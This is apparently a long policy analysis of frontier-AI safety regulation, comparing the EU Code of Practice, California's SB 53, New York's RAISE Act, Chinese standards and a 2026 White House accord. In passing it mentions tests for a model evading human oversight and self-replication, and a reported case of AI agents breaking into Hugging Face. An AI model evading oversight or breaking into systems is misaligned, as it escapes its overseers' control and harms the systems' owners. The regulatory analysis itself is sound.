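The Code's incident rules also cover less severe events than California's. According to METR, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Both rules apply even when an incident causes fewer than fifty casualties and less than a billion dollars of damage.

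### What the Code leaves to the company

The company still chooses the most important number, the threshold for unacceptable risk. Like SB 53, the Code doesn't clearly rule out a threshold of ninety-nine successful break-ins out of a hundred, but the hypothetical developer would have to explain to the AI Office why a model that succeeds ninety-eight times is acceptable. If the explanation is absurd, the Commission can argue that the developer has failed to mitigate a systemic risk, which would violate the Act even if the developer has fully followed its own framework.

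Writing in AI Frontiers, Papadatos wants regulators to eventually set the acceptable level of risk themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Papadatos accepts that AI risk management is not yet mature enough to set such figures for every risk. Nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI-assisted attack the way engineers estimate the failure rate of an aircraft part.

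CSET argues, more optimistically, that companies can't adjust their tolerance for risk shortly before a release because they must define it in advance. This is only partly true, because signatories can update their frameworks when they think it appropriate, provided they record how and why in a changelog. A company under commercial pressure could still raise a threshold before a release, but it would have to send its reasons to the regulator.

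Much also depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code applies to safeguards, safety margins and risk tiers. It defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which leaves much open to interpretation. Many measures must also be at least "state of the art", a standard that changes as methods improve. Campos argues that such rules are harder to game, because each detailed measure serves a broader goal and a company can't claim success by satisfying the measure alone. He is probably right, but their looseness also makes a breach harder to prove. A regulator can easily show that a company skipped a required test, but showing that its safeguards were not appropriate could take a long argument between experts.

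Some risks fall outside the Code. AI Frontiers points out that a model used only for a company's own research is not covered, because the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market. This gap matters most for loss of control, since a developer might give its most capable model a lot of freedom in-house long before selling it. SB 53 addresses the gap better because its reporting duties also cover internal use.

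Protection for whistleblowers is also weak. Campos recalls that it was in the first three drafts but not the fourth, and he guesses that a large company objected. The final text mentions not retaliating against staff only as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The drafters asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel, and METR now lists an online tool for this purpose. A separate directive also protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

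### A new model under the "similarly safe or safer" exemption

Developers often release a large model together with smaller, cheaper versions. Testing every version to the same depth would waste effort, so the Code lightens the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Campos gives the example of Anthropic's three model sizes. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it can focus most of its assessment work on Opus.

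Suppose the hypothetical developer released a large model in March and wants to release a small one in June. It first has to show that the large model can serve as the reference. The large model qualifies if it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, the AI Office has received its report, and nothing since then suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know the large model well enough to compare the two. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models this well.

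The developer then compares the two models one risk at a time. The scores here are invented, and a higher score means a more capable model.

| Test | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 71 | 64 |
| CBRN knowledge | 58 | 49 |
| Evading human oversight | 9 | 9 |
| Successful break-ins per 100 attempts | 12 | 8 |
| Persuading people in long conversations | 33 | 41 |

The small model scores no higher than the large one on CBRN weapons or loss of control. The exemption applies if the developer also foresees no new way for the harm to happen and knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

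The developer needs outside evaluators for harmful manipulation, even though it doesn't need them for CBRN weapons or loss of control. It trained the small model on long sales conversations, and the model has become better at persuading people. The Code lets companies disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, but an increase from 33 to 41 would be hard to describe as minor.

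Suppose the small model succeeds in eight of a hundred attempted cyberattacks, and the filtered model it is compared with succeeds in twelve. The small model could still be more dangerous to the public if the developer has left out its filter for hacking requests to make it cheaper to run. The comparison covers safeguards as well as scores, so the developer would have to restore the filter or give up the exemption for cyber offence.

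The exemption saves less work than Campos suggests when he says very few specific things are left to do. A developer that meets its conditions does not have to arrange outside evaluation, give evaluators free access after release or publish a summary. It still has to run its own tests and send the AI Office a model report that justifies the comparison.

The large model may stop being a valid reference if attackers later defeat its safeguards. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Risk could also build up over a series of comparisons. If the small model becomes the reference for a third model, and the third for a fourth, minor increases in risk could add up to a significant one. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out, although the AI Office would receive a report at every step and could object.

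### Who signed, and what Meta has to show

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and so to only a few of these companies. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

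Meta, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic, five of the twelve companies whose safety policies METR compared, are not on the list of signatories. Neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Not signing is legal, and some of these companies may not offer a covered model in the EU. Meta refused publicly. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in a July 2025 post, reproduced by Mondaq, that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

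A company that doesn't sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the Code in a "gap analysis". When Meta refused to sign, according to AI Frontiers, its safety framework left out loss of control. A gap analysis would have shown this. Meta could then have added the missing tests, or argued from other evidence that its models weren't capable enough to pose that risk. Arguing that the risk didn't matter would have been much harder, because the Act requires every developer it covers to deal with systemic risks.

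The Code therefore also affects companies that reject it. They can choose different measures, but the Commission is likely to ask them to explain why those measures are as good as the Code's. The Commission also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. This added scrutiny is fair because the regulator has more to find out about these companies, but it makes the Code less than fully voluntary.

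Meta might instead try to stay outside the Act. Campos mentions a notice on Meta's download page telling users not to deploy a model in the EU, but doubts that the AI Office would accept this as enough. Meta has more time for its older models, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to Latham & Watkins.

### Enforcement since August 2026

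The duties in Article 55 applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able, through the AI Office, to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. AI Frontiers nevertheless doubts that such fines will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

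Requests for information are a natural first step because they take the regulator little effort and can lead to stronger action if the answers are poor. Outsiders will find this stage hard to follow because the Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers hand over. A company could add a safeguard after an awkward question from the regulator without the public hearing of it.

Campos expected enforcement to be gradual. In August 2025, he guessed that companies would have to fulfil about three quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. He could imagine a large fine against Meta within a year or a year and a half if it kept refusing to cooperate, probably followed by a court case. Mid-2026 was just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so any progress by then came from companies preparing for enforcement. He had reason to expect some, because company representatives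 had told him that they gave the Code much higher priority than the Seoul commitments. They were speaking to a supporter of the Code, but their account fits how firms usually treat a legal deadline.

Enforcement also depends on staff. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They praise the existing staff but complain that nobody there is assigned to follow frontier AI development. Without such staff, the AI Office would struggle to judge whether a company's measures were still state of the art, and would have to rely on the company's own account.

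### Too heavy, or already out of date?

Before the Code came out, 46 technology executives asked the EU for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models. The Code requires a lot, including risk tiers and a committee to oversee risk, neither of which appears in Article 55. But Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, says in the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that model providers "obtained important concessions" and have no excuse not to uphold the Code. A company that thinks the Code goes beyond the Act can also decline to sign, but it then has to persuade the Commission that its lighter approach is enough.

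The burden would be harder to justify if the rules reached many more companies. The drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest. CSIS found about eighteen models above it in May 2026, which suggests the threshold did not yet cover hundreds, even if that was an undercount.

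The criticism that the Code is dated is stronger. Its drafters knew of models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Opus, but developers have since released much stronger ones. Some of the Code's requirements can accommodate newer models without any change to the text. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or a new capability undermines them. They must also generally update the model reports for their most capable models every six months.

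The Code itself changes more slowly. The drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and guidance from the AI Office in between. A two-year cycle would bring the first review by the summer of 2027. Until then, the fixed parts of the text will become outdated. For example, ten professional hackers with €1 million can do more damage with the AI models of 2026 than with those of 2025, so defending against them already requires stronger security. Under the Code, companies are to consider their own models' capabilities when setting security goals, but it doesn't specify how much stronger their defences should become as attackers get better tools.

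## The case for government standards that judge a policy's content

Under the EU Code, a company still chooses its own threshold for unacceptable risk, although it has to defend that choice to a regulator. Some people want government to go further and decide what a policy must contain to be good enough. They point out that a company can comply with SB 53 while promising very little, and they don't expect publicity to fix this. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's November 2025 paper on the law.

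The group favours the two duties in New York's original RAISE Act, which are to maintain reasonable safeguards (including cybersecurity) and not to release models that pose an unreasonable risk. The group would also let federal agencies set formal standards and enforce them. Using careful companies' existing practices as a starting point, the standards could make some of them minimum safety measures. An agency could also change which models the law covers and what a framework must contain, without waiting for Congress. Because all of this is slow, the group wants federal experts to have emergency powers to use if a catastrophe is imminent.

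The main advantage of a reasonableness duty is that legislators don't have to know in advance which safeguards work. American courts have applied this kind of test to drivers, doctors and manufacturers for more than a century. They ask what a careful person would have done, given how likely and severe the harm was and how much preventing it would have cost.

The hypothetical developer with the 99-in-100 threshold could follow its own policy and still release a model that has no filter and succeeds 98 times in 100. Under a reasonableness duty, the state could argue that a filter costs little, that rivals use one and that the model can break into almost any mid-sized company. The state would still have to show that such attacks could together cause harm on the scale the law covers.

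A duty of this kind could also help if all companies weakened their policies together. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most of the industry didn't provide radios either, but the court rejected that defence. A judge could likewise find that every AI company's filters are inadequate, though this would take strong expert evidence.

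### The reasonableness duty in New York

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. The text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying a model. It separately banned any deployment that would create such a risk. A developer could therefore install every appropriate safeguard and still break the law by deploying a model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

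The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability", meaning liability that doesn't depend on carelessness. That label may overstate how strict the ban was, since a court would find it hard to call a risk unreasonable if nobody could have known about it. But the ban was still broad. The bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except use for development, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied to a dangerous model that the company never sold.

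Governor Hochul agreed to sign only if the legislature changed the bill. City & State New York (2025) called her amendments "a complete rewrite" and reported that legislators at first couldn't accept weakening the bill that much, but later strengthened her proposal. The resulting law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), contains neither the safeguards duty nor the ban.

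| | Passed in June 2025 | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Release | No release that would create an unreasonable risk | No ban; the framework describes how the developer decides |
| Test records | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Public summaries of assessments and results |
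| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Court orders | The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation | The penalty clause provides only for fines |

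*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the amendment as narrower coverage, lower penalties and a later start. It doesn't mention the loss of the safeguards duty and the ban, which matters more than any of these changes because New York could have used those provisions to challenge a weak policy. The state can now mostly challenge a company only for failing to follow its own policy.

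Some of the original remains. The legislature's findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A court might use this sentence to interpret an unclear provision, but the state can't fine a company for ignoring it. The new definition of harm is also broader in one respect because, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), legislators removed the requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This makes it easier to count harm from a third party's misuse, but the definition now mainly determines which risks a developer has to write about.

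The law also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law and require additional reporting. The office could probably make the invented developer publish its threshold as a number, but it probably couldn't make the developer lower that number, because the law doesn't require safeguards to be adequate.

### An agency or another outside judge

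The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give an Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for company frameworks and would require a review of them at least once a year. For the largest developers, licensed outside organisations would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be weaker than New York's original one. For example, a model might greatly speed up the search for new medicines but slightly raise the chance of a deliberate pandemic. If the benefits were large enough, its safeguards would pass, even if a cheap filter would remove most of the danger. A court applying a reasonableness test would ask why the developer hadn't installed the filter.

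The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Supporters of federal standards also disagree about whether to give up state laws in exchange. The bill grew out of a June draft that would override some state laws, and MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling that "a generational mistake".

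Anthropic supports outside judgement too, though it would itself be judged. The February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers and "determine which such arguments are adequate", referring to developers' arguments that their models are safe. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, its developer should argue convincingly that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.

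Anthropic prefers such arguments to a fixed list of tests because it can't yet specify in much detail which tests and safeguards will be needed. It accepts that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. National regulation could solve this problem, in which case Anthropic wants countries to align their standards of evidence so that they don't compete by loosening them. Until then, standards bodies or auditors could review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

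This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if others don't. Anthropic may also have a commercial interest in these recommendations. It expects to meet them at two of the policy's four capability thresholds whether or not others do, so making them compulsory would burden less careful rivals more. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and a company that has written several versions of its own safety policy is well placed to know how much such documents depend on their author's judgement.

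### China's pass marks

China already judges AI services against detailed government standards, though mostly for other risks. The underlying rules, the Interim Measures of August 2023, require providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

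The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, gives concrete criteria for that assessment. It is formally only recommended, but its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses. A company that can't launch without passing the assessment has a strong reason to follow the standard.

| What the standard covers | Minimum |
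|---|---|
| Model outputs free of all 31 listed risks | 90 percent of the sample |
| Bank of test questions covering those risks | 2,000 questions, with monthly updates |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 |
| Library of keywords for filtering | 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, with 96 percent passing |
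| Training data checked by software | 10 percent of the data, with 98 percent passing |

The test includes questions that the model should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. These include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a private compliance site, testers draw 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

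These rules leave a company little room to set its own criteria. It can't remove a risk from the list or lower the pass mark. Each of the 17 risks concerning political and other prohibited content or discrimination needs at least 50 test questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It also writes its own procedure for deciding whether an answer contains a risk. This freedom matters more because a lenient marker could turn a score of 85 percent into 90.

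The standard may also be less strict in practice than it looks. The 90 percent pass mark is in the main text, but most of the other numbers are in an appendix "for reference". CSET, which translated the text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

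The standard mainly concerns a chatbot's output. Its 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power, nine kinds of discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. None is specifically about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A 90 percent pass mark would be far too low for those dangers, because a model that gave working instructions for making a pathogen to one in ten people who asked would be disastrous.

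The list of risks also shows how a government can use safety standards to control political speech. That is a good reason to limit such standards to narrowly defined physical and economic harms, as the American proposals do, but it doesn't justify letting each company decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

### Frontier safety policies in China

For catastrophic risks, Chinese developers rely mostly on voluntary documents. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework that resembles Western companies' safety policies. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can lead a developer to restrict further development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and the two organizations offer it as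 an example for other developers.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence, but it has not published the results. None of the twelve policies METR compared came from a Chinese company.

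Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require evaluations for catastrophic risk and oblige frontier developers to maintain safety policies, which would bring its rules closer to California's. They see the existing numerical standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards for dangerous capabilities too. Even if regulators are willing, setting those standards would be much harder. A tester can count offensive answers in an afternoon, but finding out whether a model would really help someone make a weapon can take months, and experts may still disagree about the result.

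### Whether regulators could do this well

The most serious objection to government standards is that current tests are weak. If Anthropic can't say in advance which evaluations will show that a model is dangerous, an agency with less information is unlikely to do better. But this objection applies mainly to standards that set fixed numerical thresholds, because a regulator can judge a company's argument that its model is safe without prescribing how the company makes it.

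Britain took this approach to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. From 1992, operators had to write a safety case for each installation and have it accepted by the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator. Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement for AI. However, oil engineers could draw on decades of accidents and on well-understood facts about gas, fire and steel. AI developers have no comparable record, so a regulator might accept well-written arguments that nobody can check.

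Critics also doubt that governments can hire enough people who understand frontier models. The case of the Boeing 737 MAX partly supports them. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the aircraft's safety certification, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. If a long-established regulator became that dependent on a manufacturer, a new AI agency could too. But Congress responded by tightening oversight of manufacturers, and nobody seriously proposed leaving certification to Boeing alone.

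Governments can also build expertise. In November 2025, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government reported tests of fifteen code-generation models, two of which it rated high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from the models. Governments can also charge developers for the cost of this work, as New York will do with large developers to fund its new office.

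Fixed numbers also go out of date. China's standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document and took effect 21 months later. It partly deals with this problem by fixing the size of the question bank but requiring companies to update the questions every month. The FRONTIER Act relies on regular reviews instead, but the Under Secretary could only raise, not lower, the computing threshold that decides which models the law covers. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

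A general duty stays relevant longer because what counts as reasonable changes with the technology. Its drawback is vagueness, which was Hochul's complaint about New York's original bill. A developer might learn only in court that its safeguards were inadequate. An agency could reduce that uncertainty by publishing minimum measures, and the general duty would still cover dangers those measures missed. New York nearly had both, but the law that created its new office also removed the duty the office could have spelled out.

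## The case for voluntary commitments under a single national rule

President Trump says AI companies should police themselves, and his administration wants Congress to stop the states from regulating them. Many people agree with him about the states but still want federal law to put duties on the companies. Both groups want preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, so they look more united than they are.

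### Replacing state law with other duties or with none

The administration comes closest to wanting no legal duties for severe risks. In a 2026 legislative proposal, the White House asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws" in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, the proposal protects children, communities and creators. If that summary is right, company policies on biological weapons or loss of control would stay voluntary.

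The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. The libertarian Cato Institute is open to a federal framework for frontier AI if the framework overrides state law, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to a proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell.

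Others would replace the state rules with federal duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes it as making the California, New York and Illinois regime federal. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework with severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions for government procurement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. Senator Wiener, who has offered SB 53 as a national standard, calls it "absurd" for Washington to pass no rules and tell the states not to pass any either.

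Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). However, FINRA is a weak precedent for voluntary commitments, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it and a federal agency supervises it.

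### Speed, China and security expertise

A company can rewrite its safety policy in a week, while New York's RAISE Act will have taken about a year and a half from first passage to take effect. Supporters of voluntary commitments also value the freedom to try different methods before anyone knows which works, though SB 53 already leaves companies most of that freedom.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that American developers will lose their lead over China if they have to satisfy state regulators first. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* approvingly quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as saying "We've got to let the private sector cook". Adam Thierer of the same free-market think tank told Congress that costly local rules would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).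 But China's security assessments can also delay a launch. A rule that delayed every American release by months could matter in the competition with China, though none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval.

The security argument is stronger. Federal agencies have classified knowledge about nuclear weapons and foreign hackers that a state office in Albany or Sacramento can't match, so they are better placed to test whether a model gives dangerous help. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for such tests. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, but the signed version cut this to 30 after industry pushback, including from Sacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

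This expertise is a reason for the federal government to do the testing, but not a reason to make the tests voluntary or for California to stop requiring companies to publish their policies. A developer could both give its model to federal testers and publish a framework under SB 53.

### How far the state laws conflict

Sacks has pointed to 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures as proof of "50 states going in 50 different directions". But most bills fail, and many of the ones that become law fund research or set up task forces. Commonplace cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that found 276 AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, of which only 33 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI.

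Three laws matter for company safety policies, and they are very similar. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, groups them around the same three elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This support for what the states have done is notable because the institute generally favours free markets.

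Two laws strictly conflict if obeying one means breaking the other, and none of the known differences between these three state laws creates such a conflict. New York requires a more detailed framework, which a developer could also publish in California and Illinois. Illinois requires a yearly audit, which the other two states don't forbid. Where reporting deadlines differ, a company can meet the shortest. The developer in the earlier examples could write one framework that meets the strictest requirement on each point and use it in all three states.

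The company would still have extra costs. It must file separately with each state, and three states could fine it for the same broken promise. State officials may also interpret similar wording differently, and New York's new office can add reporting rules. In a Hoover Institution interview, *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares such costs to the tolls that slowed shipping on the medieval Rhine. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, replies that they are "a rounding error" for the few rich companies covered. Weinberg is probably right about the current laws. The costs would be more serious if twenty states each had their own audit regime, and Michigan and Massachusetts already have bills that would create one.

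Kevin Frazier makes a better argument in the Yale Journal on Regulation. A developer can't afford to train a separate model for each state, the way a farmer can build separate pig pens for the Californian market, so a state rule that changes how a company trains its model affects users everywhere. This would have been a serious objection to New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases. It is less persuasive against SB 53, which requires a developer to change its training only if the developer's own framework promises a change.

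Perault and Ramaswamy also think some state laws may be unconstitutional. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, states may not place excessive burdens on trade between states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A disclosure law with modest costs should be easier to defend than the pork rules.

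### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the administration also calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which have their own safety policies, did not sign.

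The accord is two pages long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four points, under which each company agrees to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems
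2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work
4. put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing the controls and receiving the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but commits the signatories to them whether or not that happens.

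The third point looks more demanding than the Illinois audit, because the auditor assesses both whether the company followed its procedures and whether the controls work. But the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A filter designed to stop half of all hacking requests would pass if it stopped half of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. None of the four points mentions publishing the results.

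Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. If the invented developer signed and then never hired an auditor, no regulator could fine it under the accord, and no court could order it to hire one. It could also hire an auditor and ignore the findings. Duball also notes a New York Times report, published the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The accord's internal teams are meant to prevent this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether executives listened to them.

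A state law, SB 53, could make part of the accord enforceable. If a signatory falsely announced that an auditor had approved its biosecurity controls, it could violate the law's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A federal law that preempted SB 53 without replacing it would remove that check.

The accord's vagueness is also a risk for the companies. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep their promises and that no threshold defines a failure. Emil Michael, an official on the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls against a company that doesn't "cooperate". The government did so in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali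 and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended the restrictions within weeks. Signatories may therefore feel more pressure to comply than the text suggests, but that pressure depends on who is in office and could serve aims other than safety.

Several signatories don't regard the accord as sufficient. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and two months later Amodei published five principles for AI legislation. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, these include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a government power to block a model's release or internal use if its risks are unacceptable. So a company can sign a voluntary accord without believing that commitments should stay voluntary.

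### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

The Biden administration had also tried voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies made eight promises to the White House on safety testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024.

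The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own public documents and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Companies scored highest on watermarking and other ways to show where audio and images come from, with an average of 92 percent. That average is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent, which was still the best result.

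Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen got nothing and none scored more than two thirds, so the average can't exceed 21 percent. The paper gives it as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another, and only the lower figure is possible. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

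Wang and colleagues caution against reading too much into these scores. Apart from one promise about public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish what they did, so a zero may mean that a company kept quiet. That can be sensible when the subject is how it protects its model weights. A point is also limited evidence, since it usually rests on the company's own account. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though its end-to-end encryption makes abuse harder to detect.

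The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had strong commercial reasons to advertise anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Every question also counts equally, so a company can offset the lack of a programme against insider threats by offering AI training to students.

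The 53 percent average is therefore poor evidence that companies broke almost half of their promises, though it does suggest that the public couldn't tell whether they had kept them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, explaining what they did to keep each promise. For the September accord, that would be the end of March 2027, but unlike SB 53, the accord's four points require no public report.

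### Federal pressure on the states

Two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on those laws, and supporters later withdrew a second attempt from the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order instead. An order can't repeal state laws, so he used it to threaten to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy.

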